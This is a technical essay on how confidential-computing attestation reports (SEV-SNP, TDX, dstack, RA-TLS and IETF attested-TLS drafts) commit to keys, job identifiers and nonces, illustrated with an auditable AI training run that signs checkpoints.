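When a JSON object contains two members with the same name, some parsers keep the first and others, including Python's standard parser, keep the last. If the purpose label appears twice, the code inside the VM could request a report for a login key while an auditor using Python reads "checkpoint". Many parsers also store numbers in a format that cannot represent 9007199254740993 and return 9007199254740992 instead, so job identifiers should be text even if they look like numbers. A verifier can guard against both problems by rejecting duplicate names and checking that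 re-encoding the parsed values reproduces the original bytes.

TupleHash, which Kelsey and colleagues specify in the same NIST publication, builds the length prefixes into the hash function. It accepts a sequence of strings and converts each one with

encode_string(S) = left_encode(len(S)) || S

where len(S) is the length in bits. The function left_encode writes a number in as few bytes as it can, after one byte that gives their count. The name "run-1" has 40 bits, which is 28 in hexadecimal, so its prefix is 01 28. The 44-byte SPKI of an Ed25519 key has 352 bits and gets the prefix 02 01 60. After the last string TupleHash appends the output length, which is 256 bits in the table, and passes the whole to a variant of SHA-3. A separate "customization string" takes the place of the label. Kelsey and colleagues illustrate the effect with ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd"), which have different hashes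 although the joined text is the same.

TupleHash hashes a flat sequence, so it also doesn't record where one of two adjacent lists ends and the next begins. It doesn't define what each position means either. If one program puts the node's index before the number of nodes and another does the reverse, they will interpret the sequence ("2", "8") differently. The version field therefore has to identify the layout. TupleHash also gives unrelated results for different output lengths, so a job that needs both a 64-byte value and a 32-byte one has to compute the hash twice instead of truncating the longer result.

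Libraries for TupleHash exist, such as tiny-keccak for Rust, but many programming environments have only SHA-256 and its relatives. NIST decided in March 2025 to revise the publication by Kelsey and colleagues, so a convention that adopts TupleHash should name the 2016 edition. For the training job, SHA-256 over length-prefixed fields is good enough and easier to reproduce. If the lengths follow the left_encode rule, the input begins with the byte 01 because the label comes first and is short. Every SPKI begins with the byte 30, so a labelled input can never equal the input to one of the older, plain SPKI hashes.

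### What a training run should commit to

An unambiguous encoding guarantees that the auditor sees the same values that the measured code hashed. Those values may still be false, so the auditor has to ask where the code got each one.

The key, its algorithm and its purpose are the most trustworthy values because the reviewed code generates the key and contains the purpose as a constant, so nothing outside the VM can influence them.

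The job identifier usually comes from a scheduler that the company runs on the host. If the scheduler passes in "run-12", the report proves only that the code received and hashed that text. The company could have started ten jobs under that name and published the report of only one. Hashing does stop anyone from changing the identifier later, which is useful if the company has to commit to a name before it knows how the run will turn out. Alternatively, the auditor can send a random identifier at the start. The report cannot be older than that message, so the identifier also serves as a nonce. The code can also generate a random identifier inside the VM, which is nearly certain to be unique but does not connect the run to any name the company uses elsewhere.

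Encrypting an identifier sent to the VM does not make it more trustworthy. In dstack, a customer can send encrypted environment variables to a VM through the untrusted host. zkSecurity found that the host can replace the encrypted file, because anyone can obtain the application's public key and encrypt other values with it. The measured configuration lists which variables may be set, which keeps the host from adding dangerous ones, but it does not fix the values of the listed variables. A job that read its identifier from such a variable would report whatever the host had written there. zkSecurity recommended signing the encrypted values, and Phala expanded its documentation and planned an authentication mechanism of its own.

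A configuration hash is more useful, provided the code computes it from the bytes it actually loads. A hash supplied by the scheduler is just another identifier. The code has to read the settings for the model, the optimiser and the data once, then hash and use those same bytes, since the host might supply a different file on a second read. The hash also covers only the text of the configuration, not the files it refers to. zkSecurity describes this problem for dstack's container settings, which can refer to a container image by a changeable tag such as "latest". Someone with access to the image registry can point the tag to another image, and the VM will run it under an unchanged hash. A training configuration that names a dataset by its path has the same problem, so it should include the dataset's hash, and the code should check the data against it.

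The node index matters if the run is spread over several machines. Each VM gets its index from the scheduler and cannot detect whether another VM got the same one. The auditor can demand one report for each index from 0 to the last and compare AMD's report identifiers to catch a company that showed the same VM twice. To show that the machines worked together, the code on each one has to check the other machines' reports before exchanging data with them.

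An expiry limits how long the auditor should accept signatures from a key. The code can add an expiry date to the hash, but a VM normally learns the date from the host or the network, and a host that sets the clock back can make an expired key look valid to the code. The auditor can enforce the limit more reliably with its own clock and a nonce it issues. An expiry counted in training steps needs no clock, because the code counts the steps itself.

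### Other signed fields that can carry context

SEV-SNP and TDX reports have other fields covered by the same signature, and some of them are meant for identifiers and configuration, so the job does not have to put everything into report data.

| Field | Platform | Size | Who sets it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOST_DATA | SEV-SNP | 32 bytes | The hypervisor, at launch |
| FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID | SEV-SNP | 16 bytes each | The party that launches the VM, in a block its owner can sign |
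| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG | TDX | 48 bytes each | The host, when it creates the VM |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | TDX | 48 bytes each | Software in the VM, by extension at any time |
| Report data | Both | 64 bytes | Software in the VM, anew for each report |

AMD describes HOST_DATA as data that the hypervisor provides at launch. The firmware interprets neither HOST_DATA nor report data, but a verifier must treat the two fields differently because report data comes from software whose code the verifier may have reviewed, while HOST_DATA comes from the untrusted hypervisor.

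A value supplied by the host can still be useful, because the host cannot change it after launch or hide it from the verifier. The Confidential Containers project's *Initdata Specification* relies on this property. A user writes a document with settings for the VM, and the untrusted host passes it in and places its hash in HOST_DATA or, on TDX, in MRCONFIGID. Software inside the VM must check the document against the field, and this check fails if the host alters only the document. If the host alters both the document and the hash, the VM starts, but the verifier finds an unexpected hash in the report. Without both checks, the host could change the settings undetected. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* describes a working product that performs both. A small program in the VM hashes the document and aborts the start if the result differs from the signed field, and a separate coordinating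 service compares the field with a list of permitted hashes.

Red Hat (2026) offers the same mechanism for configuring its confidential containers. The specification hashes the document's exact bytes, so the same settings written in JSON and in TOML, another text format, have different hashes, and both sides must use the same format. Users may choose SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512, and field sizes vary, so the specification cuts off the end of a digest that is too long for its field and pads a shorter one with zeros. A bug report at Red Hat describes the initdata check failing after instructions had mixed SHA-256 and SHA-384.

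On SEV-SNP, the owner of a VM can also vouch for context directly. Edgeless Systems explains that a trusted party can sign a block of data containing the expected measurement and policy. The firmware won't start the VM if either differs, and it puts a hash of the signer's public key into every report. The block also contains FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID, so a verifier who recognises the key's hash knows that the owner, not the host, chose them. Secret Network, which offers confidential VMs, uses FAMILY_ID for the machine's type and size and IMAGE_ID for the software version. If no known key signed the block, a verifier can trust these two fields only as much as HOST_DATA. Contrast uses the block without an owner's signature. It derives the public key from the block and a constant signature, so nobody has the private key, and the hash in the report shows only what the block contained.

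TDX has three fields for similar uses. The Linux kernel's *sysfs-devices-virtual-misc-tdx_guest* (2025) describes MRCONFIGID as an identifier for configuration that the owner does not define, such as the operating system's. MROWNER identifies the owner, and MROWNERCONFIG identifies the owner's configuration for the particular workload. The hypervisor interface in the Linux kernel accepts all three from the host when it sets up the VM, although their names suggest that the owner has some control over them. A verifier who finds the right owner identifier in MROWNER therefore learns only that the host put it there.

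The run-time registers are different because software inside the VM writes to them. At startup, before it requests or generates its keys, dstack extends RTMR3 with an application identifier, the hash of the container settings and an instance identifier. According to Phala, dstack hashes each event with SHA-384 before adding it to the register. Every addition is therefore 48 bytes long, so it is clear where one event ends and the next begins, although the encoding inside an event needs the same care as a hash in report data. To check the final value, a verifier repeats the calculation from an ordered log of the events. The logged values are only as reliable as their sources. zkSecurity found that two files dstack receives from the host were never added to the register, so the host could change them unnoticed. Phala responded by documenting why it considers measuring them unnecessary.

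A run-time register has an advantage over report data for a training job. Once the job has recorded its configuration hash in RTMR3, every later report from that VM reflects it, and no other program in the VM can remove it. Report data reflects only what one program submitted for one report. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, points out that long-running workloads such as training need continuing measurement to detect changes, but some platforms lack run-time registers. SEV-SNP has none of its own, though Kulke notes that privileged software inside the VM can imitate them.

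For the training job, a reasonable division is to put the hash of the run's configuration in HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID, where the verifier can compare it with an expected value, and to have the measured code refuse any other configuration. The key, its purpose and the job identifier go into the report data hash. The job identifier is needed there because HOST_DATA stays the same for the life of the VM and so cannot distinguish two consecutive jobs. The code should include the configuration hash there as well, because anyone who receives only the 32-byte commitment, without the report, cannot see HOST_DATA.

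## Dividing the 64 bytes: one hash, fixed slots or raw data

The training job's labelled SHA-256 hash takes up half of report data. The job could switch to SHA-512 and fill the whole field, put a second value next to the hash, or skip hashing and write its data directly. These are the three layouts in common use:

One digest: SHA-512(label, key, job identifier, nonce)

Two slots: SHA-256(label, key, job identifier) || nonce

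Raw data: up to 64 bytes from the caller, then zeros

The commas stand for an encoding that keeps the fields separate, such as length prefixes. The layouts differ mainly in what a verifier needs besides the report and in who controls the bytes placed in it.

### One digest over every field

With a single digest, the verifier needs the value of every field to check any of them, and if the comparison fails, it cannot tell which field caused the failure. However, the digest can cover any number of fields. Adding a field changes the digest, so verifiers that do not know about the field reject the new reports. This is inconvenient during an upgrade, but it prevents old software from accepting a report while ignoring the new field.

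Callers also can't make the hash come out as a particular value, even though the company may choose the job's name and the auditor may choose the nonce.

Umbra, whose browser client connects to services in TDX VMs, uses a very simple form of this layout. Umbra computes

report data = SHA-512(nonce || EKM)

The nonce is 32 random bytes from the client. EKM stands for exported keying material, here 32 bytes that both ends of a TLS connection derive from the connection's secrets. Each connection has a different value, and someone who only relays the traffic cannot compute it. The client derives its own copy, repeats the hash and compares all 64 bytes, so it can detect a report relayed from a different connection.

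Both inputs have a fixed length, and the server rejects any other length, so the encoding needs no length prefixes. It does need a label to distinguish it from other encodings. Without one, if the same VM also issued reports over SHA-512(key hash || nonce), a report for nonce N and exported value E would also pass as a report for key hash N and nonce E. The client chooses N, so it could set N to the hash of its own key.

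Umbra's API page, *tdx quote*, gives the formula as SHA512(nonce_hex + ekm_hex), which describes a hash over 128 characters of hexadecimal text. The server's code instead decodes the text first and hashes the resulting 64 bytes. A client written from the API page would therefore reject every genuine report.

The hash that Umbra puts in report data ties the quote to the connection but contains no key. *atlas-rs*, a Rust verifier documented on docs.rs, follows the same convention and checks the server's certificate separately, using the event log behind TDX's run-time registers. It finds the last event named "New TLS Certificate", compares the hash in that event with the hash of the certificate the server presented, and replays the log against the registers in the quote, which tie the certificate to the VM.

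*aspens*, another library on docs.rs, has a more elaborate digest:

SHA-512(DOMAIN || SHA-256(key manifest) || SHA-256(image digests) || SHA-256(report_data))

DOMAIN is a constant label, and the input called report_data is only one of the values used to compute the 64-byte field. The manifest is a list of public keys. The code removes duplicates, sorts the keys, and writes a second label and the number of keys. For each key it then writes a one-byte type, a four-byte length and the key. The same set of keys therefore always gives the same bytes, whatever order they arrive in. The three inner hashes are 32 bytes each, so the outer input needs no length fields.

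Nesting the hashes makes a single digest less inconvenient. A verifier that only needs to check the last input can take the first two hashes from whoever sends the report and compute the digest without fetching the manifest. It can then confirm that its own value went into the report, but it learns nothing about the keys.

### Two 32-byte slots

Fixed slots let the verifier check one value without having the other. If the first half of the field is the hash of the key and the second half is a nonce, an auditor who has only the key can check the first half. A monitoring program that sent the nonce can find it in the second half without any other data. The job can also answer many challenges with reports that have the same first half, which makes it clear that they concern the same key.

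The second slot can instead hold the hash of another key, such as one that customers use to encrypt data for the job. The company can then show each key only to the people who need it. Each hash should be computed over the key and a label for its purpose. Otherwise only position distinguishes the two keys, and a verifier that reads the slots in the wrong order will use the encryption key to check signatures.

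A verifier that checks one half still has to decide what to require of the other. Ignoring the other half can be unsafe, as with the job that answered status requests. A raw nonce also lets its sender choose 32 bytes at a known position in a signed report. The job can prevent this by hashing the nonce with a label before writing it, which adds a step for the verifier.

Two 32-byte slots fill the field, so adding a third value means either including it in one of the existing hashes or shrinking the slots. Four 16-byte slots would hold hashes too short to resist collisions. With slots of 24, 24 and 16 bytes, finding a collision in either of the longer ones takes about 2^96 attempts, which is still only about two and a half years of work for the whole Bitcoin network.

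Shortening a nonce weakens it less than shortening a hash. An attacker who wants to replay an old report needs one that already contains the new nonce. If the attacker has collected four billion reports, the probability that one of them matches is about 1 in 2^96 for a random 16-byte nonce and about 1 in four billion for an 8-byte nonce. So if one slot has to be short, it should be the nonce's. A SHA-384 hash and a 16-byte nonce fill the field exactly and protect the key better than two equal halves would.

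### Raw data from the caller

The hardware accepts any 64 bytes, so every other layout is built on a raw interface. Umbra's server, for example, computes its SHA-512 hash and gives it to dstack, which passes it on unchanged. It matters which programs can access the raw interface.

A person can read raw data directly from the report. Phala's *Developer Guide* has the reader submit the text "user-data" with the option "raw" and then look for the same value in the verified report. The guide presents this as the key step in proving that the reader's application is the one in the protected environment. This is weak proof, because any program that can request a quote can submit the same text. The measurements identify the application, and a fixed text adds no further evidence.

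Padding can make raw data ambiguous. An example in dstack's Rust SDK pads the text "test-data" with zeros to 64 bytes, which gives the same field as "test-data" followed by a zero byte that is part of the data. Fixed-length values avoid this. Raw data also cannot exceed 64 bytes, so a caller with more to commit to has to hash it, which means using one of the other layouts.

Verification software can also leave the layout open. The Shade Agent Framework, from the NEAR blockchain project, has a library called *shade-attestation* for checking quotes from dstack. The calling program supplies the 64 bytes it expects, and the library's checking function compares all of them with the field. In version 0.2.0, the type for the expected value is a plain array of 64 bytes, with no hash, padding rule or label.

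The library's other checks are strict. It rejects a quote unless Intel's status for the platform is "UpToDate", no security advisories are outstanding, and the processor is on a list of permitted ones. It also recomputes the digest of each event in the run-time log from the event's contents. A verifier that reads values from the log, as Umbra's does for certificates, needs this last check because replaying the logged digests alone would not detect changes to the contents. But each project writes its own code to build the expected value of the 64 bytes, and that code determines whether they commit to a key.

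### Conventions in use

Edgeless Systems does not specify the hash function, the order of the two inputs or any label for Contrast's digest of a nonce and a TLS key, so anyone writing a separate verifier has to work from the source code. CCZoo is similarly brief about Rats-TLS, a method for attested connections to enclaves in which the server puts the hash of its TLS public key in the report. The table compares these two conventions with the others. "Unspecified" means that the description does not give that detail.

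| Convention | Input, in order | Hash | Padding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Nonce and TLS public key, order unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Umbra | 32-byte nonce, 32-byte EKM | SHA-512 | None | None |
| aspens | Hashes of the key manifest, the image digests and report_data | SHA-512 over SHA-256 hashes | None | Constant at the start |
| Lit Protocol's older check | Challenge, named values in sorted order, any signatures | SHA-512 | None | Words before the parts |
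| Azure confidential VMs | JSON text with two RSA keys, configuration and 64 customer bytes | SHA-256 in Azure Attestation's check | The check ignores the other half | Member names in the JSON text |
| Rats-TLS | TLS public key | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| dstack certificates | TLS public key | Applied by dstack's code | Applied by dstack's code | Content type |
| dstack applications, 2024 | Caller's data | SHA-256 | Unspecified | None |
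| dstack applications, version 0.5 | Up to 64 bytes from the caller | None | Zeros in the Rust example | None |
| Shade Agent Framework | 64 bytes from the caller | Caller's choice | Caller's choice | Caller's choice |

The report does not show which row applies. Umbra's server, dstack's certificate code and a container that sends its own nonce can fall under different rows even when they all run on the same version of dstack.

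### dstack's tagged and raw interfaces

Containers in a dstack VM send requests over a Unix socket to a guest agent, a service in the same VM, instead of calling the TDX module themselves. The way the agent handles the containers' data has changed several times.

According to dstack's 2024 README, the agent always passed the TDX driver a SHA-256 hash of the container's data. Later versions let the caller choose. An older Python kit for dstack lists nine hash functions and a tenth option, "raw", which leaves up to 64 bytes unchanged. *tappd client.rs*, an older Rust client on docs.rs, has a separate RawQuote call that requires exactly 64 bytes.

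Version 0.5 removed the automatic hashing. Phala's migration guide replaces the old call, which took data of any length and the name of a hash function, with code that computes SHA-256 in the application and submits the 32-byte result. The new call still requires a report data argument, but Phala tells programmers who have no data to pass an empty value, so the report data in those quotes does not distinguish one request from another.

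The 2024 README has a sample request containing the six bytes 12 34 DE AD BE EF. The agent at that time put the hash of these bytes in the quote, but under the version 0.5 rules, the same request puts the bytes themselves in the quote. A verifier can identify the software version from the measurements, but it also has to know which rule that version followed. Phala's *API Reference* for dstack-cloud uses the same six bytes as the example for a parameter described as a 32-byte challenge against replay.

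When the dstack agent offered a choice of hash, it could report which one it used. dstack's Rust types for the older response have optional fields for the hash function and a prefix. These fields accompany the quote, but Intel's signature does not cover them. If the verifier takes them from the response, the sender decides how the verifier interprets the report and can even select "raw". If the agent joins the prefix to the data without a length, the boundary between them is ambiguous. The verifier should therefore fix both values in its own code.

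dstack's certificate code does not offer such a choice. It creates a TLS key and computes the report data with the call that zkSecurity quotes in its audit:

QuoteContentType::RaTlsCert.to_report_data(&pubkey)

The content type, RaTlsCert, works as a purpose label. The client has to apply the same conversion to the certificate's public key and compare the result with the report data. In its list of checks, zkSecurity shortens this to confirming that report data "exactly matches the certificate's public key", but a direct comparison would fail.

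A container can reproduce the tagged value through the raw interface because the conversion uses no secret. The content type is a constant in public source code, and the caller can supply any public key. The container can run the same function on a key of its choice, send the resulting 64 bytes to the agent, and receive a quote with the same report data that the certificate code would have requested for that key. Both requests fill the same hardware field, and the quote does not record which function filled it. The tag therefore prevents accidental confusion with applications that use a different format, but it cannot stop an application from imitating it.

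Access to the socket is therefore an important part of the separation. According to Umbra's documentation, only processes inside the protected environment can reach it, and according to Phala's instructions, a container can use it only if the container settings mount it. A verifier who has the settings can check them against the hash that dstack recorded in RTMR3 and see which containers have the socket. Only a review of those containers' code can show whether any of them passes on bytes from outside the VM.

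The client also checks that a trusted certificate authority signed the certificate, which adds a further barrier. But if the authority signs any request that arrives with a valid quote and matching report data, a container that imitated the tag would get a certificate too.

The agent could close the gap by adding its own label to each application's data and hashing the result before passing it to the hardware. Applications could still commit to anything they liked, but none could choose the final 64 bytes. Version 0.5 did the opposite. A request no longer has ten possible interpretations, and a verifier needs to know less about the agent, but each application must now distinguish its own uses of the field. Phala's sample code shows how easily that can fail. One program in its documentation submits a 32-byte nonce directly and, a few lines later, the SHA-256 hash of a JSON text containing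 a public key. Both values are 32 random-looking bytes with no label.

On dstack, the training job should therefore run in the only container with access to the socket.

### Where the verifier's nonce goes

Contrast and Umbra put the nonce inside the digest, so software in the VM has to request a new report for each challenge. The verifier who sent the nonce learns that the report is newer than the challenge. Anyone else who has the nonce and the other inputs can recompute the digest and confirm that the VM committed to a particular key, but cannot tell how old the nonce is. Umbra's reports are even less useful to third parties, because an outsider cannot tell which connection an exported value came from.

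dstack's certificate code leaves the client's nonce out. It requests the quote when it creates the certificate, before any client has connected, and the same quote then serves every client. The TLS connection supplies some of the missing freshness, since the server has to prove each time that it currently holds the private key. The client does not learn whether the VM is still running, or whether someone has extracted the key in the meantime.

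A checkpoint-signing key needs a report without a verifier's nonce, so that auditors who arrive after the run has started can use it. The company can publish this report alongside the checkpoints, and anyone can check it years later, after the job has ended. An auditor who arrives during the run may also want a fresh report for the same key.

Slots can serve both needs in a single format. The first half always contains the key hash, and the second half contains zeros in the published report and a nonce in any report that answers a challenge. A single digest can do the same if the nonce is one of the hashed fields and is left empty in the published report. The two reports then have no report data in common, so the auditor has to compute both hashes to confirm that the reports cover the same key.

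For the training job, the single digest is still the better choice. The auditor receives the key and the job identifier with the report, so being able to check one half of the field alone helps little. A SHA-256 digest followed by 32 zero bytes also leaves no part of the field for a caller to set, and the 32-byte digest is short enough to use as a GPU nonce.

When a challenge arrives, the job should take only the nonce from the request and fill in the other fields from its own memory. The auditor should fill in the nonce from their own records, because a company that supplied both the nonce and the report could reuse an old pair.

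## Key hashes in RA-TLS certificates and why the formats disagree

The training VM may have attested keys other than the checkpoint key. An auditor who wants a fresh report has to connect to the job, most likely over TLS, the protocol that secures https. The machines in a larger run may also use TLS among themselves. RA-TLS ties a TLS key to the measured code through report data, just as the job does with its checkpoint key. The auditor can therefore end up with several genuine reports that have the same measurement but commit to different keys.

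A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client sends a ClientHello and the server answers with a ServerHello. Each message contains a fresh random value and the sender's share of a key exchange. The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake so far, which proves that it holds the certificate's private key. In slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Sardar (2025) sorts methods of attested TLS by whether the hardware signs the report before, during or after this handshake. The timing limits what the hash in report data can cover. Before the handshake, the server has its own key but no information about the client. During the handshake it also has the two hello messages, and afterwards both sides have the exported keying material that Umbra hashes.

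### The 2018 design

*Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) proposed RA-TLS as a way to attest an SGX enclave without changing the TLS protocol or its libraries. The enclave generates a new key pair each time it starts, puts a hash of the public key in report data, and obtains a quote. It then makes a certificate for the key and stores the quote in an extension, an extra field that anyone can define by assigning it an identifying number called an OID. The enclave signs the certificate with its own key instead of using a certificate authority, because the client relies on Intel's signature on the quote.

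The client's TLS library runs the handshake as usual and calls a function the application registered to check certificates. That function verifies the quote, checks that the report contains the hash of the certificate's public key, and compares the measurement with the expected one. The evidence increases the certificate's size from roughly 1,100 bytes to at least 11,000.

The commitment itself is one line:

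report data = H(public key), extended to 64 bytes

Knauth and colleagues do not specify the hash function H, the bytes that represent the public key, or what fills the rest of the field. They mention DER only as the format in which their library returns the key and the certificate. Two encodings of the key, three hash functions, and zeros either before or after the hash already allow ten different values for the same key (SHA-512 leaves no room for zeros). They tell the client to check that the hash is "present" in the report, which rules out none of these values. They built prototypes for three TLS libraries and wrote the hash computation separately for each.

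These details don't matter while one team writes both ends of the connection, but they became a problem when several projects implemented the design independently. Cen and Middleton, in *Unifying Remote Attestation Protocol Implementations*, describe "tiny but incompatible differences" between Gramine, RATS-TLS, Open Enclave and Intel's SGX SDK. They list the OID, the supported kinds of quote and the hashing of the key among the gaps in the 2018 design.

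Cen and Middleton worked with others to close those gaps at the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation. The result, interoperable RA-TLS, takes its OID and evidence layout from a draft of version 1.1 of the *DICE Attestation Architecture*, a specification by another industry group, the Trusted Computing Group. The evidence is a CBOR value preceded by a tag, a registered number that identifies its type. Gramine and RATS-TLS have implemented the common format. The DICE specification is still changing, and version 1.3 (2026) reached public review in July.

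### Gramine's two formats

Gramine runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX enclaves and can create RA-TLS certificates for them. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning* describes a legacy format, which predates the common specification, and a standardized one. In the legacy format, the extension holds only the quote:

report data = H(key)

extension = quote

In the standardized format, the enclave first writes a list of claims in CBOR. One of them, "pubkey-hash", is the hash of the public key in DER form. Report data then holds a hash of the whole list:

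claims = CBOR("pubkey-hash": H(key), other claims)

report data = H(claims)

extension = quote, claims

Gramine's documentation does not name the hash function or describe the padding in either format. "DER" is also ambiguous for RSA keys, which can be encoded in DER either as a bare key or as an SPKI. Anyone writing a separate verifier has to get these details from the source code or the consortium's specification.

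To see how different the two inputs are, suppose that the key's SHA-256 hash is the only claim and that the list is a simple CBOR map. The outer hash then covers 47 bytes:

A1 6B "pubkey-hash" 58 20 [32-byte hash of the key]

A1 opens a map with one entry, 6B introduces a text of 11 characters, and 58 20 introduces 32 raw bytes. A real list may encode the hash differently, for example with a hash function identifier beside it. The legacy input is the DER key itself, which begins with the byte 30.

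A verifier for the legacy format rejects a certificate with only the standardized extension because it cannot find the OID it knows. If it were given the extracted quote, its check would still fail because it would compare H(key) with H(claims). A verifier for the standardized format rejects a legacy certificate because the certificate has no list of claims to hash. Using SHA-256, the SPKI and zero padding in both formats would not make either verifier accept the other format.

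The standardized format needs two comparisons where the legacy format needs one. The verifier hashes the claims exactly as they arrived and compares the result with report data. Then it hashes the certificate's public key and compares that with "pubkey-hash". The first comparison detects an attacker who keeps a genuine quote but rewrites the claims to name K_bad, and the second detects one who copies a genuine extension whole into a certificate for K_bad.

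In return, an application can commit to more than a key without running out of space. Knauth and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as the usual pattern for SGX attestation before RA-TLS, in which the enclave writes its key and a response to the verifier's nonce into a manifest and puts the manifest's hash in the report. The certificate also carries the claims as bytes, so the verifier does not have to reproduce their CBOR encoding. But the name "pubkey-hash" identifies the value only as the hash of a public key, without indicating what the key is for.

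In either format, a matching key hash doesn't identify the code in the enclave, because anyone can run their own enclave and produce a certificate whose hashes all match. Gramine's verification library therefore also checks four values that describe the enclave, including its measurement, but an operator can skip any of these checks by setting the value to "any".

### Certificates with both extensions

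Gramine currently puts both extensions in every RA-TLS certificate, so that old and new verifiers can each find the one they support, and plans to drop the legacy extension later. Each certificate needs two quotes, because a quote has only one report data value and the two formats require different values.

A verifier that supports both formats has to run every check on the same quote. Suppose a company updates its client to read the key hash from the standardized extension but leaves the old code that reads the measurement from the legacy quote. An attacker can run their own program in a genuine enclave to obtain a quote and claims that commit to their key, K_bad. Since RA-TLS certificates are self-signed, the attacker can then make a certificate for K_bad that contains this quote and its claims, along with a legacy quote copied from the honest enclave's certificate. The updated client finds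 the right measurement in the legacy quote and the right key hash in the other, and accepts K_bad.

The simplest rule is to use the standardized extension if it is there, check it completely, and ignore the legacy one. If the standardized extension fails, the client should reject the certificate and not try the legacy quote, because a program that produces one good extension and one bad one is not behaving as the reviewed code should. A client that checks both extensions should require the same measurement in each. A client that relies on another claim, such as a purpose, cannot accept a certificate with only the legacy extension, which has no room for it.

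A verifier can try the formats in any order without creating a new ambiguity, even though neither hash input begins with a label. A DER key always begins with the byte 0x30, while a CBOR list or map begins with a byte between 0x80 and 0xBF, so the two inputs can never be equal. This difference is a coincidence of the two encodings, and it would not distinguish a DER key from another DER structure hashed by a third format.

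### Hashing the client's nonce or the handshake

An RA-TLS certificate exists before any client connects, so its report cannot contain a client's nonce. Cocos AI, whose software runs AI workloads in confidential VMs, gets around this by creating the report during the handshake. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the server reads a nonce from the field of the ClientHello in which clients normally name the website they want, and computes

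report data = SHA3-512(DER key || nonce)

Plain concatenation is safe here because the DER key comes first and includes its own length. The result is exactly 64 bytes long, like a SHA-512 hash, so a verifier that assumes the wrong function gets a mismatch with no indication of the cause.

At the IETF, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose a more general method that needs no separate nonce. The certificate stays an ordinary one, and the report travels next to it in the same handshake message. Their draft began as a redesign of an earlier one, the IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026). The value that goes into the report is called the attestation binder, and both sides can compute it in two steps:

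attest_base = Expand(0, "attestation base", H(hello messages), n)

s_attest_binder = Expand(attest_base, "attestation", H(server's SPKI), n)

The client's binder, c_attest_binder, uses the same formula with the client's SPKI in place of the server's. Both SPKIs are DER-encoded. Expand stands for HKDF-Expand-Label, H is the hash function negotiated for the connection, n is its output length in bytes, and 0 stands for n zero bytes.

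HKDF-Expand-Label is a function that TLS 1.3 already uses to derive its keys. Its arguments are a secret, a label, some context and an output length. For an output of one hash length, it comes down to a single call of HMAC, a hash function with a key. With SHA-256, the HMAC input in the first step is

00 20 16 "tls13 attestation base" 20 [hash of the two hello messages] 01

and in the second step, with attest_base as the HMAC key, it is

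00 20 11 "tls13 attestation" 20 [hash of the SPKI] 01

The first two bytes give the output length, and the label and context are each preceded by a one-byte length. TLS prefixes every label with "tls13 ". This encoding therefore separates its fields and labels its purpose more fully than any of the certificate formats above.

The one-byte length also explains why the second step hashes the key first. It limits a context to 255 bytes, which is enough for the 91-byte SPKI of a P-256 key but not for the 1,974-byte SPKI of an ML-DSA-65 key. The May 2026 version by Sheffer and colleagues added the hash for this reason.

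The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who has the two hello messages and the server's certificate can compute the binder. This is harmless because the binder only has to be different for every connection, and the hardware's signature shows where the report came from. Each side contributes a random value and a key exchange share to the hello messages, so neither can force the hash of those messages to repeat.

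Umbra's exported keying material would identify the connection just as well, but it does not exist until the handshake is over. The IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026), a competing draft, therefore specifies sending the attestation evidence after the handshake. Another draft submitted to the IETF cites the vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 as evidence that attestation during the handshake fails in practice.

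### Fitting a binder into the field

In TLS 1.3, the binder is 32 or 48 bytes long, depending on whether the client and server agree on SHA-256 or SHA-384, so one server may need both lengths for different clients. Report data is always 64 bytes long, and the May draft has no rule for the remaining 32 or 16 bytes. The newest version, from August 2026, has the same formulas and still no rule. It proposes a thin software layer, a "shim", between the TLS library and the protected environment, and leaves the details to the implementer.

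Some attestation interfaces do not have this problem. Arm's older interface for small devices takes a challenge of 32, 48 or 64 bytes, according to Arm's *Initial Attestation report*, so a binder of either length fits as it is. Arm's confidential VMs accept only a 64-byte challenge. Fossati (2023), a co-author of the TLS draft, pointed to the fixed size in *configfs-tsm*, during an exchange about the Linux report interface.

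Programmers who have to fill the field could reasonably do any of the following:

- write the binder and then zeros;
- ask HKDF-Expand-Label for 64 bytes instead of 32 or 48;
- write the binder and then the hash of the public key.

Requesting 64 bytes instead of 32 changes the whole binder, including the first 32 bytes, because the output length is part of the HMAC input. The first two bytes of that input become 00 40 instead of 00 20.

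In the draft's formulas, the public key's hash goes into the binder and cannot be recovered from it. But a later passage requires the client to hash the server's key and check that the result matches the key hash "included in the Evidence". A programmer who reads only that passage might therefore put the key's hash in the second half of the field, after the binder. The two values fill the 64 bytes exactly with SHA-256 but need 96 with SHA-384, so the design fails on the first connection that uses the longer hash.

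Filling the bytes after the binder with zeros is the best choice, since it works for both lengths and matches most other conventions. Until the draft specifies the padding, though, two programs that follow it correctly can reject each other's reports. They can also fail because they follow different versions. Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues report in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125* that version 03 made the binder independent of the keys that TLS derives. Version 04, from May, changed the formula again. The August version is the sixth revision since the first and expires in February 2027.

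### One key on both sides of a connection

The client's and server's binders use the same label and start from the same attest_base. They differ only in the public key, so they are equal if both sides present the same key.

The server sends its report first, so if the client and server binders are equal, a client with the same key can send the server's report back as its own. The server computes the client's binder, finds it in the report and accepts, even though the client could be an ordinary computer with a stolen copy of the key. If the binders differed, a thief would need a protected environment with the right measurement to issue a report for this handshake.

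An attacker without the private key cannot do this. The client also has to sign the handshake, and it cannot send back the server's signature because TLS 1.3 puts different text into client and server signatures. The draft assumes that the key is created inside a protected environment and never leaves it, which rules out sharing a key between machines. But administrators often install one certificate on a group of servers, and they could easily do the same for a training run whose machines attest to one another.

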